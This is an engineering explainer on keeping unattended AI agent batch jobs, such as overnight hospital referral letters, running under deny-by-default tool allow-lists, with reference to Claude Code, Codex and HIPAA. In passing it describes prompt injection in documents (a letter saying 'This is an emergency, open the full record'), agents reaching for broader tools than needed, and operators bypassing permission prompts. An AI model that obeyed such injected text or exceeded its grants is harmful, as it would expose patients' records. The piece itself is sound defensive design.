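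For three steps, anyone can work this out on paper. In general, Wang and Li prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. It is hard even if the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different people. The proof relates it to coloring a map so that no two neighboring regions match, with steps as the regions and people as the colors. (Strictly, the proof colors the points of a network, of which a map is a special case.)

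The result is less discouraging in practice because real workflows have few steps. Trying every assignment of 1,000 employees to five steps would take 10^15 attempts. But if a step has at least five authorized people, one of them will always be free to do it, since the other four steps can occupy only four people. The search can leave such steps until last and try combinations only for steps with fewer than five authorized people. There are at most 5^5, or 3,125, such combinations. This shortcut works when the rules only require the same person or different people for certain steps. If rules can refer to other relationships, such as working in the same department, Wang and Li show that a comparable shortcut probably doesn't exist.

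A hospital also needs to know whether the work can continue when someone is absent. Wang and Li call this resiliency and distinguish absences before the work starts from absences during it. A nightly job is most like their "decremental" case, in which people leave partway through and don't return before the end. Checking for this kind of resiliency is even harder in general, but it is easy in the scan example because losing either Ana or Ben stops the work.

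If no rules link the steps of an agent job, the operator can tell whether the allow-list will stall it by comparing the tools it needs with the tools it has been granted. But it is hard to know in advance which tools the job needs, because the agent chooses its steps as it reads each letter.

*Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2019) studies workflows whose steps vary from one run to the next. A workflow is strongly satisfiable if every possible set of steps has a valid assignment of users to steps. Ten independent either-or choices can produce 1,024 sets, and each needs its own check. The method also requires a written specification of every branch. An agent that is free to choose its tools has no such specification, so the operator can't be sure that it has checked every route unless ordinary code limits the choices.

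Crampton and colleagues also define a weaker standard, which requires a valid assignment for only a stated share of the possible sets of steps. They suggest that an organization might accept 99%. That could be reasonable for purchase orders that people handle one at a time, but it would be far too low for a batch that stops at the first failure. If 1% of the hospital's letters couldn't be completed, a run of 2,000 would have about two chances in a billion of finishing. The standard also counts possible sets of steps, not letters, so a type of letter that arrives every day counts no more than one that arrives once a year.

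A permitted choice can rule out a later step. Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011), in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, describe a workflow that begins with one task and continues with either of two others. In a hospital version, the first task opens a case and the second either approves it or sends it back. Carla may do all three tasks, Dev may only open cases, and nobody may approve a case that they opened. If Carla opens the case, nobody can approve it, so it can only be sent back. If Dev opens it, Carla can do either. An agent that assigns the opening task to whoever is free could rule out approval before anyone knows whether the case deserves it.

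Basin and colleagues call this an obstruction. In this example, they solve it by stopping Carla from opening cases, a stricter rule that gives the workflow more ways to finish. They prove that deciding whether such a solution exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as an NP-complete problem.

The paper also helps explain why people disagree about the word "deadlock". It treats obstruction as a generalization of deadlock, but in its mathematical notation, a deadlock is any state from which a process can take no further step. The scan request that stops when Ben is at home is deadlocked by that definition, but not by the one Coffman and colleagues use, because Ben isn't waiting for anything. Someone who has to repair the job will find the narrower definition more useful, since it distinguishes a missing person or permission from a chain of waits that has to be broken.

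### How the damage spreads

Suppose the letter job starts at 10 p.m. and takes ten seconds per letter. Without interruption, it would finish soon after 3:30 a.m. If it stops after 686 letters, at about 11:54 p.m., it sits idle for eight hours until a clerk approves the call at 8 a.m. The remaining letters then take until nearly 11:40 a.m. An urgent referral near the end of the pile misses the 9 a.m. clinic meeting, although the agent could have handled it with the tools it had. If the approval covers only that one call, there is a 73% chance that a later letter will stop the job again.

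Other work suffers while the job waits. If it has locked a clinic's waiting list, the reception staff who arrive at 7 a.m. can't add patients to it. Coffman and colleagues note that during a deadlock, tasks that don't need the held resources may continue, but the system performs worse without those resources. They also warn about jobs that acquire several valuable resources and then wait a long time for one more. An agent that locks records as it goes and asks for permission late could easily become such a job.

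Stopping the job by force can duplicate or lose work. If the job saves each letter as it finishes, 686 patients are on the waiting lists and 1,314 are not, and someone has to make sure that a restart doesn't add the 686 a second time. The letter that caused the stall may be half done, with the patient on the list but no confirmation sent. If the job instead saves everything at the end, killing it discards nearly two hours of work. Coffman and colleagues suggest treating the cost of taking a resource away as effectively infinite when a task would lose its progress, which is one reason operators let a stuck job wait.

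After a few such mornings, the hospital's staff will want the prompts to stop, because they see the stalls six nights out of seven but may never see the harm that the allow-list prevents. The OneDev issue illustrates this pressure. When opencode's sub-agents hung because the option for skipping permissions didn't reach them, OneDev's service desk pointed to an environment variable that does the same thing and that sub-agents typically inherit. The variable stops the hang by removing the prompts for the main agent and everything it starts.

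A related request, OneDev's *Add toggleable environment variable for dangerously skip permissions in the workspace specs*, would turn the workaround into a setting. The single switch recommended in the discussion would cover both automated and interactive use, so it would also remove the prompts when someone is there to answer them. That may be acceptable in an isolated workspace that contains only code. In the hospital, it would let the agent make any call its tools allow on any patient's record, just to fetch two scans a night. The switch takes one line to set and works immediately, whereas finding the letter that stopped the job, and the tool it needed, could take most of the morning.

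## How can a batch job keep running without loosening the list?

The hospital can keep prompts from stopping the job without switching them all off. It can have the system immediately refuse any call the list doesn't cover, find most of the missing grants before the job starts, and set aside the few letters that still need a person. Each measure deals with a different cause of the stall, so one job may need several.

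### Refuse at once

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `dontAsk` permission mode denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, including calls that match an ask rule, and "the session never waits for input." Calls that match an allow rule still run. If the hospital's agent calls `get_outside_scan` at midnight, the call is denied and the agent continues the job without waiting for an absent clerk.

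Under `dontAsk`, the agent needs no grant to read files in its working folder or run shell commands that Claude Code treats as read-only, so the mode isn't strictly deny-by-default. If the hospital kept blood-test results in the same folder as the letters, the agent could read them too. To prevent this, the hospital would have to move the results or write a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

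Since version 2.1.302, an unattended run that starts with no mode set also denies calls that need approval. But some operators connect a permission host, a program that answers prompts on a person's behalf, and by default the run waits for it. If the host forwards each prompt to the clerk's screen, the job would stall again. When nobody is available, Anthropic's `--permission-prompts none` option makes Claude Code deny the call without consulting the host. The option also tells the model that nobody can approve the call and that it should not retry. That should prevent most retry loops, but a model can fail to follow an instruction, so the hospital should also cap repeated calls in ordinary code.

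Codex relies more on its sandbox. As of May 2026, `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs, starts in a read-only sandbox unless the operator allows more, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval setting, `never`, that turns off prompts and leaves Codex to do what it can within the limits. A more granular setting automatically rejects some kinds of prompt and still shows others. This approach also avoids waiting, but a sandbox restricts what commands can reach rather than which tools an agent may call.

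These settings change often. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that Codex is retiring `untrusted`, a policy that prompted before every change. Its replacement prompts only when the agent tries to go beyond its sandbox. A team that used the old policy as a checkpoint for ordinary edits would lose that checkpoint unless it wrote new rules.

Claude Code has changed too. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* warned that a run would abort if the agent attempted a shell command without the required grant. By September the warning was gone, and the documentation described the run continuing after a denial.

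A similar change affected Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model reviews calls. In March 2026, auto mode ended an unattended run once that model had blocked 3 calls in a row or 20 in total. By November, the agent kept working after reaching either limit, though the blocked call still didn't run. Refusals under an allow-list don't count toward either limit.

Suppose the hospital handled all 2,000 letters in one auto-mode session, with four reviewed calls per letter, and the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of those calls, the rate Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. The 20th block would come after about 5,000 calls, so the March version would end the run near letter 1,250. The November version would finish all the letters, with about 32 calls blocked. But Anthropic had introduced the limit to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something its user wouldn't want, and unattended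 runs no longer have that protection, so the hospital would need its own limit. It should also set the permission mode explicitly and, after every upgrade, test what happens when the agent makes a call it hasn't been granted.

### Check the tools before the job starts

A refusal keeps the job moving but doesn't get the letter done. If the hospital forgot to grant `send_confirmation`, the system would refuse all 2,000 confirmations by morning. A preflight check prevents this by comparing the tools a job will need with the tools it has, before the job starts. If N is the set of needed tools and G is the set of granted ones, the job may start when:

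N − G = ∅

The job starts only if the grants include every tool it needs. If `send_confirmation` is missing, for example, the job doesn't start, and the team knows which grant to ask for. It's best to run this check in the afternoon, while the person who can add the grant is still at work.

The check has to compare tool names and also confirm that each tool will be usable for the whole run. A tool behind an ask rule counts as missing, because nobody will be there to answer. Each grant also has to outlast the run. If the grant for `send_confirmation` expires at midnight, the job passes a check at 10 p.m. and then fails with 720 of 2,000 letters done.

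The tools also have to be available when the job starts. Claude Code reports which tools and tool servers it has loaded in one of the first messages of a run, so a script can compare that report with N. This matters because Claude Code skips a server whose configuration is invalid, continues the run and exits without an error. The report isn't conclusive, since a remote server may connect only when the agent first calls it. Codex can do part of this check itself, because `codex exec` exits with an error if a server that the operator marked as required fails to start.

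A preflight check would catch a tool that a vendor had renamed overnight before the change affected every item. But if the check required `get_outside_scan`, the letter job would never start, although 99.9% of letters don't need that tool. The hospital should keep one list of tools that every letter needs and another of tools that only some letters need. The job should stop if a tool on the first list is unavailable, but only give a warning for one on the second.

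### Plan each letter first

When a job has fixed steps, a programmer can read N from the code. The hospital's agent chooses its steps as it reads, so N can differ from letter to letter. One answer is to separate the planning from the work. At 3 p.m., an agent whose only tool is `read_letter` goes through the day's letters and lists the tools each one will need. Ordinary code then checks each list against the granted tools and sends the clerk any letter that needs a tool not yet granted. At three seconds a letter, the planning takes 100 minutes, which leaves her time to decide before she goes home.

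A plan can include a request for a tool but must never give the agent access to it. For example, a letter might contain text saying that the agent needs `export_records`. Because the planning agent can't call that tool or change the list, the text can at most cause a false request to the clerk.

Planning requires an extra pass through the letters, and it misses some needs. If a letter doesn't mention a scan, the agent finds out about it only when it opens the patient's record that night.

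### Learn the list from a trial run

A trial run can produce the tool list that the security officer wants to see before she approves the job. The team runs the agent on a sample of past letters and replaces the real tools with stand-ins that return old data and change nothing. The agent may call any of them, and the software records each call. If the job needs six tools, one trial can find all six, whereas a job that stopped at each refusal would take six nights. AWS's enforcement system can be set only to record its decisions, but the calls still run, so a trial that relied on this setting would also need a test copy of the records to be safe.

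The recording may include tools the agent called but didn't need. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes choose a broad tool when a narrower one would do. If the agent used a general database query on 40 letters that `find_patient` could have handled, the team should remove the query tool and run those letters again. An injected instruction in an old letter could also have made the agent call a tool, so a person has to review the recorded list before the team grants the tools on it.

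A trial also can't prove that the list is complete. Suppose a share p of all letters needs some tool that the team hasn't thought of. The probability that a random sample of n letters contains none of them is:

(1 − p)^n

If p were 1%, a sample of 300 would miss the need about 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the approximation p ≈ 3/n. After 300 letters with no unmet need, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of letters have one, or about 20 letters in a batch of 2,000.

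A larger trial lowers the bound slowly. The hospital would need 6,000 trial letters with no failure, or three days' post, to lower it to one letter a night. It would need about 117,000, or two months' post, to show that a job that stops at the first missing grant would finish on 95% of nights. If one letter in a trial of 300 had an unmet need, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that future letters resemble the sample. Letters from July are weak evidence about flu season, and a newly opened clinic may send new kinds of referrals. The team should deliberately include some unusual letters but count them separately, because the bound applies only to a random sample. A new model version needs a new trial, because it may call different tools for the same letters.

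### Set aside the letters that need a person

No practical trial can rule out every missing grant, so the job needs a way to continue when it meets one. An exception queue lets it continue by setting the affected items aside for a person. The batch runner is the ordinary program that feeds letters to the agent. When the system refuses `get_outside_scan` for one letter, the runner moves that letter to the queue and starts the next, so the missing tool delays one letter instead of 1,300.

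This works best if the runner starts a separate agent session for each letter. In a single long session, the text of each letter stays in the model's context, so an instruction injected in one letter could affect all the later letters that night. The model might also carry on with a refused letter instead of stopping. Separate sessions cost more because the model has to process the hospital's instructions 2,000 times.

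The queue entry should give the clerk enough information to decide without repeating the agent's work. For the outside scan, she needs the letter, the exact call the system refused, the steps already completed and the time by which the patient needs an answer. If the entry said only "Permission denied", she would have to search the logs for the rest.

Reviewing the queue takes staff time. If each decision takes five minutes, two letters a day take ten minutes, and 20, the trial's upper bound, take an hour and 40 minutes. If the clerk has only an hour, she clears 12 of the 20, and the queue grows by eight letters a day. It is worse if nobody is assigned to the queue, because a refused letter can sit there indefinitely while the job appears to run perfectly.

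Repeated requests also help show whether the list is too strict. If the clerk approves 58 of 60 requests for outside scans in a month, the hospital may decide to grant the tool, limited to scans that belong to the patient named in the current letter. The security officer makes that decision during the day with a month of cases to review, whereas someone reacting to one bad morning might remove all the prompts.

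The runner also needs a limit on queued letters, beyond which it stops the whole job. If a hospital system fails at 1 a.m., every later letter could end up in the queue, and the clerk would arrive to find more than 900. Only two exceptions are expected on an ordinary night, so the runner might stop and alert someone once 50 letters are waiting. A lower limit would catch a fault sooner but might also stop the job when one practice sends 20 unusual letters together.

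### Save the work, then resume

When a letter needs only one decision, the job can save its progress on the letter, release anything it has locked, and finish the letter after the clerk decides. This avoids handing all the remaining steps to a person. It also removes both of the true deadlocks in the earlier examples, because the job no longer holds the patient's record or a worker slot while it waits.

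Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how Claude Code supports this. A hook, here a script that checks each call before it runs, can allow the call, deny it, ask a person or return "defer". For letter 687, the steps would be:

1. The agent calls `get_outside_scan`, and the hook returns "defer". The call doesn't run.
2. The agent's turn ends. Claude Code saves the session and gives the runner the tool's name and arguments.
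3. The runner releases the patient's record, puts the request in the clerk's queue and starts letter 688.
4. The clerk approves the request at 8 a.m., and the runner resumes the saved session.
5. The same call goes to the hook again. The hook finds the approval and returns "allow", so the call runs and the agent continues with the letter.

Claude Code handles only the session, not the hospital's lock on the patient's record, so the runner has to release the lock in step 3, take it again in step 4 and check whether the record has changed. If another clerk added the patient to the waiting list at 7:30 a.m., the agent's remaining steps may no longer be right.

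"Defer" works only in unattended runs and only when the model makes a single call in that turn. If the model makes two calls together, Claude Code ignores the deferral and applies the ordinary permission rules. If an allow rule covers `get_outside_scan`, the call then runs without any decision. A tool that depends on deferral therefore shouldn't have an allow rule, and it doesn't need one because the hook can supply the approval in step 5.

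If the runner resumes with a new prompt while the decision is still pending, the model answers the prompt without the scan, so the runner should resume without one until the clerk has decided. Claude Code also doesn't restore most permission modes on resuming, so the runner has to set `dontAsk` again. If the server that supplies the scan tool is unavailable, the call stays pending and the run reports that the tool is missing.

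A deferral has no time limit. Claude Code keeps the session on disk for 30 days by default, which gives the clerk plenty of time but also leaves a transcript about a patient outside the hospital's record system.

### Make repeated calls harmless

Resuming the deferred call doesn't duplicate anything, because the call hasn't run yet, but the steps around it can be repeated. For example, the runner might crash after the agent sends a confirmation but before recording the result. When the runner restarts that letter, the agent may send the patient a second confirmation or add the patient to the waiting list twice.

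The hospital can prevent this by making repeated calls harmless, a property engineers call idempotence. For each action, the runner creates a fixed key, such as "letter 687, confirmation", and passes it to the tool. The mail system stores the key with the result. If it receives the same key again, it returns the first result and sends nothing. The runner has to create the key because a model might write a different one on its second attempt.

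A stopped job needs the same protection. If an operator ends a Claude Code run with the standard termination signal, the program leaves the current turn unfinished and continues it when someone resumes the session. Without that protection, any action that completed just before the signal could happen twice.

The agent can try to fetch the scan before it changes anything, so that if the call is refused, nothing is left half done. For an urgent referral, it may be better to put the patient on the waiting list first and add the scan later. The hospital should choose the order of steps for each kind of letter and write that order into the runner.

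### Approve one call, for a limited time

By the time the clerk approves the request, the agent's turn has been over for hours, so her approval has to specify exactly what the agent may do when the session resumes. "The agent may use `get_outside_scan`" is too broad, because an injected instruction could then make the agent fetch someone else's scan. Limiting the approval to "scan 5521, for the patient in letter 687, once" prevents this.

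Exact arguments matter particularly with Claude Code because the hook can replace the call's arguments when it returns "allow". Anthropic designed this so that a person's answer can reach the model, but the call that runs may then differ from the one the clerk saw. The hook should compare the final arguments with the approved ones and defer again if they don't match.

The approval should also expire. The clerk judged the request using the patient's record as it stood at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. By Friday, the patient may have moved to another hospital or refused the referral. If the approval lasts until the end of the working day, a session that resumes after that has to request approval again. A shorter period would be safer, but it would cause more repeat requests when the scan server is down.

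Approvals given before the run must stay valid until the job reaches the letter. If the clerk approves a scan at 4:45 p.m. and the approval expires at midnight, it will be useless if the job doesn't reach the letter until 2 a.m. An expiry time of 7 a.m. would cover the whole run.

### Set a deadline with a safe outcome

A request can still go unanswered, so it needs a deadline and a rule for what happens then. The rule must never treat silence as approval. According to Anthropic, when a permission hook in Claude Code exceeds its time limit, 600 seconds by default, the program blocks the call and the agent's turn continues. Before version 2.1.210, the program reported the timeout to the model as a user rejection, and unattended sessions stopped to wait for input. Codex also doesn't run an action if its automatic review times out.

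If the hook fails with an error, Claude Code by default moves on to its ordinary permission rules. A call with no matching allow rule would still fail in an unattended run. But if the hospital had allowed `send_confirmation` and used the hook to check the address, a crash would let the message go out with the address unchecked. Recent versions have a setting that blocks the call instead, and the hospital should test it by making the hook fail on purpose.

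If the hook waited ten minutes for a reply from the clerk's phone each time, 20 exceptions would add three hours and 20 minutes to the run. When nobody is on duty, the hook should defer immediately and let the queue handle the deadline.

A routine referral letter can wait until morning, but refusing the agent's tool call for an urgent one protects the records system at the patient's expense. If an urgent letter has waited 15 minutes, the runner could phone the duty doctor. She could then handle the referral herself, using the hospital's emergency access if necessary, so the agent would need no new tools.

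The whole job also needs a deadline. At 6:45 a.m., the runner could finish the current letter without starting another, then release its locks before reception opens at 7. Any letters not yet started would go back to the staff as ordinary work.

### One night with 2,000 letters

In a hypothetical but ordinary overnight run, two letters need an outside scan. Letter 1,500 mentions its scan, so the planning agent finds it in the afternoon and the clerk approves that one call before she leaves. Letter 687 doesn't mention a scan, so the agent discovers the need only in the patient's record, at about 11:54 p.m., and the hook defers the call.

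The job continues with letter 688 and finishes at about 3:33 a.m. At 8 a.m., the clerk spends five minutes on the request for letter 687 and approves it. The agent finishes that letter a few seconds later, before the 9 a.m. clinic meeting.

| | Job waits at each missing grant | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Letters finished by 8 a.m. | 686 | 1,999 |
| Letters still waiting at 8 a.m. | 1,314 | 1 |
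| Requests the clerk reads | 2 | 2 |
| Last letter finished | 11:39 a.m. at the earliest | About 8:05 a.m. |

The clerk makes the same two decisions under both designs. Under the first design, the job would stop again at letter 1,500, at about 10:15 a.m., and any wait for her second answer would delay the finish further.

If requests averaged two a night, the hospital would have more than five on about six nights a year. If the true rate were at the trial's upper bound, 1,980 letters would finish overnight and the clerk would have about 20 to read, or fewer if the planning agent caught some in the afternoon.

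### Report what is unfinished

The morning report has to give every letter exactly one status, such as finished, waiting for a decision, failed or not started, and the totals should add up to 2,000. The first line might read: "1,999 finished. 1 waiting since 11:54 p.m. for approval of an outside scan." The report should also name the person responsible for the waiting letter and give their deadline.

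The runner should get these numbers from the systems that did the work, because the agent's own summary isn't a reliable source for them. It should check that each finished letter has an entry on a waiting list and a record of a sent confirmation. This covers all 2,000 letters without anyone reading them, and it would catch a letter that the agent skipped without attempting the call.

A program's exit status can be misleading too. When Claude Code defers a call, it labels the result "success" and records the deferral in a separate field, so a scheduler that checked only the label would count letter 687 as finished. Claude Code's final message can also list every call it denied, which the runner can use to decide which letters to set aside. But the agent may have finished a letter in another permitted way after a call was denied, and an empty list doesn't prove success, because the agent may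 never have tried a step that the letter needed.

Later jobs need the same information. If a second program calculates clinic capacity from the waiting lists at 4 a.m., the runner should flag the one missing referral in the data it passes on. If it sent only a general "job complete" message, the second program would treat the lists as complete and report the wrong capacity.

### Match the remedy to the job

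An exception queue suits referral letters because each letter stands alone. Other jobs need a different combination.

| Type of job | Remedy to rely on | What happens when a grant is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same steps for every item, such as appointment reminders | Preflight check | The job doesn't start, and the team adds the grant |
| Separate items with varying needs, such as referral letters | Trial run and exception queue | The item waits while the others finish |
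| Occasional calls that need a person's judgment | Save and resume, with an exact approval | The item continues after the decision |
| Items that can't wait until morning | Deadline and a person on call | Someone takes over the item |
| A summary that can tolerate gaps | Immediate refusal | The summary lists what it leaves out |
| A result that misleads unless it is complete | Preflight check, with the result kept as a draft | Nobody sees the result until every item is in |

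The last type is the hardest to keep running. If the hospital has to report how many patients have waited more than a year, leaving out 20 difficult records could make the figure wrong, and those records may well be the ones with the longest waits. The job can still process the other records overnight, leaving only those 20 for the morning, but it can't release the figure until someone has dealt with them.

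## When is the restriction worth its cost for health data?

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals, health insurers and their contractors handle patient records. Two sets of HIPAA regulations affect an agent's tools. The Privacy Rule limits who may use or share patient information and how much they may use or share. The Security Rule covers the electronic systems that hold this information.

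### What HIPAA asks of an agent's tools

The Security Rule's access-control standard comes close to deny-by-default. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires an organization to keep out any person or software program to which it has not given access rights. An agent is a software program, so it needs access rights just as a nurse does. KFMC's *Technical Safeguards*, an annotated copy of the regulation, adds that the organization's policies for granting those rights must be consistent with the Privacy Rule.

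The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard, in sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d), requires an organization to take reasonable steps to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for its purpose. According to the Department of Health and Human Services guidance *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, written policies for internal uses must identify who needs access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. An operator can turn such a policy into tool grants fairly directly. A billing agent might have `read_visit_note`, limited to the visits in tonight's batch. If it instead had a tool that returned whole medical records, the organization would have to state and justify that access in its policy.

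HHS doesn't require review of each use, so the standard is compatible with an agent reading records all night without approval. Routine disclosures don't need individual review either, if the organization has a standard protocol for them. But the organization has to check each non-routine disclosure or request against written criteria. A hospital could therefore write an allow rule for a monthly report in a fixed format and an ask rule for anything else the agent wants to send out. The guidance doesn't specify whether software may do the individual review, so a human reviewer is the cautious choice.

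The standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by one, but not uses within the organization. The exception applies when the hospital's referral agent requests a scan from another hospital to treat a patient, but not when the agent opens that patient's record in its own hospital. The hospital may still let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the whole record, as long as its policy explains why. Even for the exempt request, the agent needs access rights under section 164.312.

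Section 164.312 also requires a unique name or number for each user and a way to record and examine activity. If the agent worked through a nurse's login, the log would show its reads as hers, so the agent should have its own account. The section also lists automatic logoff as an "addressable" measure, which leaves organizations some room to choose an alternative. Automatic logoff might end a job's session while the job waits for a clerk's approval.

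### What the rules leave open

The access-control standard covers access to systems and doesn't mention individual tool calls. A hospital could give an agent one account that can query the whole patient database, write "use only what you need" in the prompt, and argue that it had granted access rights. That argument is weak under the minimum necessary standard, because narrower tools are an obvious reasonable step. But the standard doesn't specify how narrow a tool must be. It is also unclear whether an agent can count among the "others involved in treatment" who may see a whole record.

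Changes to the Security Rule might settle some of this, but not soon. HHS proposed extensive amendments in January 2025. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda moved expected final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. The fall 2026 agenda still gave July 2027, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*. Until HHS finalizes changes, hospitals are working with the version of section 164.312 it last amended in 2013.

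HHS finalized a revision of the Privacy Rule in November 2026, with compliance due by July 19, 2027. Its 2021 proposal would have lifted the minimum necessary standard for disclosures that coordinate an individual's care. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* explains that HHS dropped this exception after commenters persuaded it that the change would erode public confidence in medical privacy. An insurer whose agent arranges home care for its members therefore gets no new freedom to share whole records. The rule also allows for AI that receives and sorts patients' questions about an organization's privacy notice, provided patients can still discuss the notice with a knowledgeable staff member. That agent would need the text of the notice but no tool that opens a patient's record.

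### How a vendor sets its defaults

In organizations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in Manual mode, which asks the user to approve actions, unless someone has chosen a different starting mode. Without that configuration, these sessions now start in auto mode.

The configuration changes only the starting mode. The terminal displays a message that Shift+Tab switches to auto mode, and users can still choose the mode that bypasses permission checks. To rule out auto mode, an administrator has to disable it in the organization's managed settings.

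Manual mode is also a poor match for the minimum necessary standard. It prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If a developer left a spreadsheet of patients in the project folder, the agent could read it without triggering any of those prompts.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, chose the opposite default when it gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Anthropic reports that Garner used managed settings to start them all in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how this replaced lists of approved commands, which Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, found tedious to maintain by hand. The lists also kept rejecting piped commands, which pass the output of one command to the next. Magnussen kept one restriction by setting auto mode not to approve emails, Slack messages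 and other communication with people.

This is a vendor's customer story, and it mostly concerns software development. Garner connected Claude Code to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, but Vorwerck doesn't report whether agents could reach patient records through them, or how often auto mode wrongly blocked an action or let a harmful one through. Developers combine shell commands in more ways than anyone can list in advance, while a nightly hospital job may need the same four or five tools every time. Garner's trouble with command lists is therefore a good reason to avoid them for open-ended programming, but weak evidence against using a short tool list for a fixed job.

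### An override that the law requires

Besides limiting access, section 164.312 requires a procedure for obtaining necessary health information during an emergency, which implies that keeping people out of a record can harm patients. Hospitals often provide this as emergency access, also called break-glass, a logged override that gives staff access outside their normal permissions. The regulation doesn't define an emergency, so a power failure might qualify as well as a patient's collapse.

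Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) write in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that wrongly blocked access can worsen a patient's condition and even lead to death. According to the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), more careful permissions would not remove the need for an override. Care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, so clinicians sometimes have to bypass them.

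Once staff have an override, however, they may use it routinely. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that the researchers did not consider them exceptions, which suggests that the normal permissions didn't fit the work. Checking the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative. Yeng and colleagues likewise warn that emergency access can lead to a great deal of unauthorized access and produces so much data that people struggle to tell by hand which uses were legitimate.

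Other hospitals block little and rely on the log. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) attributes this to the difficulty of writing and maintaining access rules in advance. The University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million accesses through one record system in a single week. At five seconds each, reviewing them would take about 5,600 hours, or a full week's work for 139 people. The paper proposes having software look for an explanation for each access, so that people review only those without one. If software could explain 95% of them, reviewing the remaining 200,000 would still take seven people working full time.

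A log also reveals misuse only after someone has seen the record. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a large academic medical center whose monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff between January and July 2018 for opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital could identify and warn them, but it couldn't undo the access.

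Overrides for medicines have a similar problem. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, describes nurses using the override, which skips the pharmacist's check, when nothing was urgent. Possible causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about when an override was allowed. One remedy in the review is to require a stated clinical reason for each override, which also helps administrators find out why nurses need it.

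### Should an agent hold the override?

The safeguards on emergency access are designed for human users. A doctor gives a reason, knows that someone may question it later, and can lose her job for snooping. An agent can supply a plausible reason every time, but an audit doesn't deter it. It may also read documents that outsiders wrote. If a referral letter contained "This is an emergency, open the full record", an agent with emergency access might comply.

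Another objection is that there would be too many overrides to review. If an agent handles 10,000 documents a day and uses the override for 1% of them, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of those 100 uses would need more than eight hours every day. The override log would soon go unread, as other hospital logs already do.

Emergency access for the agent could help when a patient deteriorates at 3 a.m. and the only doctor on duty is busy. But if the hospital can predict which tools the agent will need, it can add them to the ordinary allow-list, with limits. Rostad and Edsberg's logs support this, since the informative reasons staff gave for using exceptions pointed to ways of meeting the same needs without them. If the hospital can't predict the need, a person should decide whether the emergency justifies access.

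So an agent should have a tool for reaching someone who holds a general override, rather than holding one itself. If a hospital can't guarantee that anyone will answer, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) offers a more limited design. Its system assesses evidence of an emergency and issues a signed token that specifies which records the holder may see and for how long. The records must be the smallest set relevant to the emergency, and each use is auditable. The design isn't specific to AI agents. If a hospital adapted it for one, the evidence should come from a source the agent can't write to, such as a bedside monitor, so that the agent can't declare an emergency itself.

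### Coding finished visits overnight

After each visit, a hospital's billing staff assign the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that the insurer needs before it pays. Suppose an agent drafts the codes for 3,000 visits a night. The minimum necessary standard applies in full because billing isn't treatment.

The agent needs `list_finished_visits`, `read_visit_note`, `look_up_code` and `save_draft_codes`. `read_visit_note` should open only the visits in tonight's batch. The agent doesn't need to search for patients by name, send email or submit the claim, so the hospital should leave tools for those tasks off the list. If a note refers to an operation report that the agent can't open, the system refuses the call and puts the visit in an exception queue for a human coder.

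If 1% of visits end up there and each takes a coder four minutes, the queue takes two hours a day. The annual cost of false refusals is:

cost = N · f · c

The yearly cost of an allow-list is the number of items processed, times the share wrongly refused, times the cost of each refusal. Take an invented example, whose figures a hospital can replace with its own. With 1,095,000 visits a year, a 1% refusal rate and $3 of staff time per refusal, the list costs about $33,000 a year. If a serious leak of records would cost the hospital $2 million, the list pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by about 1.6 percentage points. A strict list is easy to justify here because the claims it delays still get paid, whereas a leak can't be undone.

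### Routing urgent laboratory results

Suppose a second agent routes 200 urgent laboratory results a night to the doctors responsible. At 2 a.m., the laboratory reports that a patient's potassium is high enough to stop the heart. The patient moved to intensive care an hour earlier, and the care-team list still names a surgeon who has gone home. The agent tries to call `get_bed_location` to find the patient, but nobody granted it that tool. If the result sat in a queue until 8 a.m., as a visit note would, the patient could die before a doctor saw it.

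The same formula applies, but c is now very large. Even if the list wrongly refused only one result in 10,000, it would affect about seven patients a year. Granting more tools lowers f, but never quite to zero. A good fallback lowers c without giving the agent access to anything else.

The fallback should be ordinary software that doesn't depend on the agent. It starts a timer when the laboratory releases the result. If no clinician has acknowledged the result within ten minutes, it pages the duty doctor, and after another five minutes it alerts the laboratory technician to phone the ward. The duty doctor can use emergency access if the patient isn't normally hers. The same timer also works if the agent crashes, the network connection fails or the agent sends the result to the wrong person.

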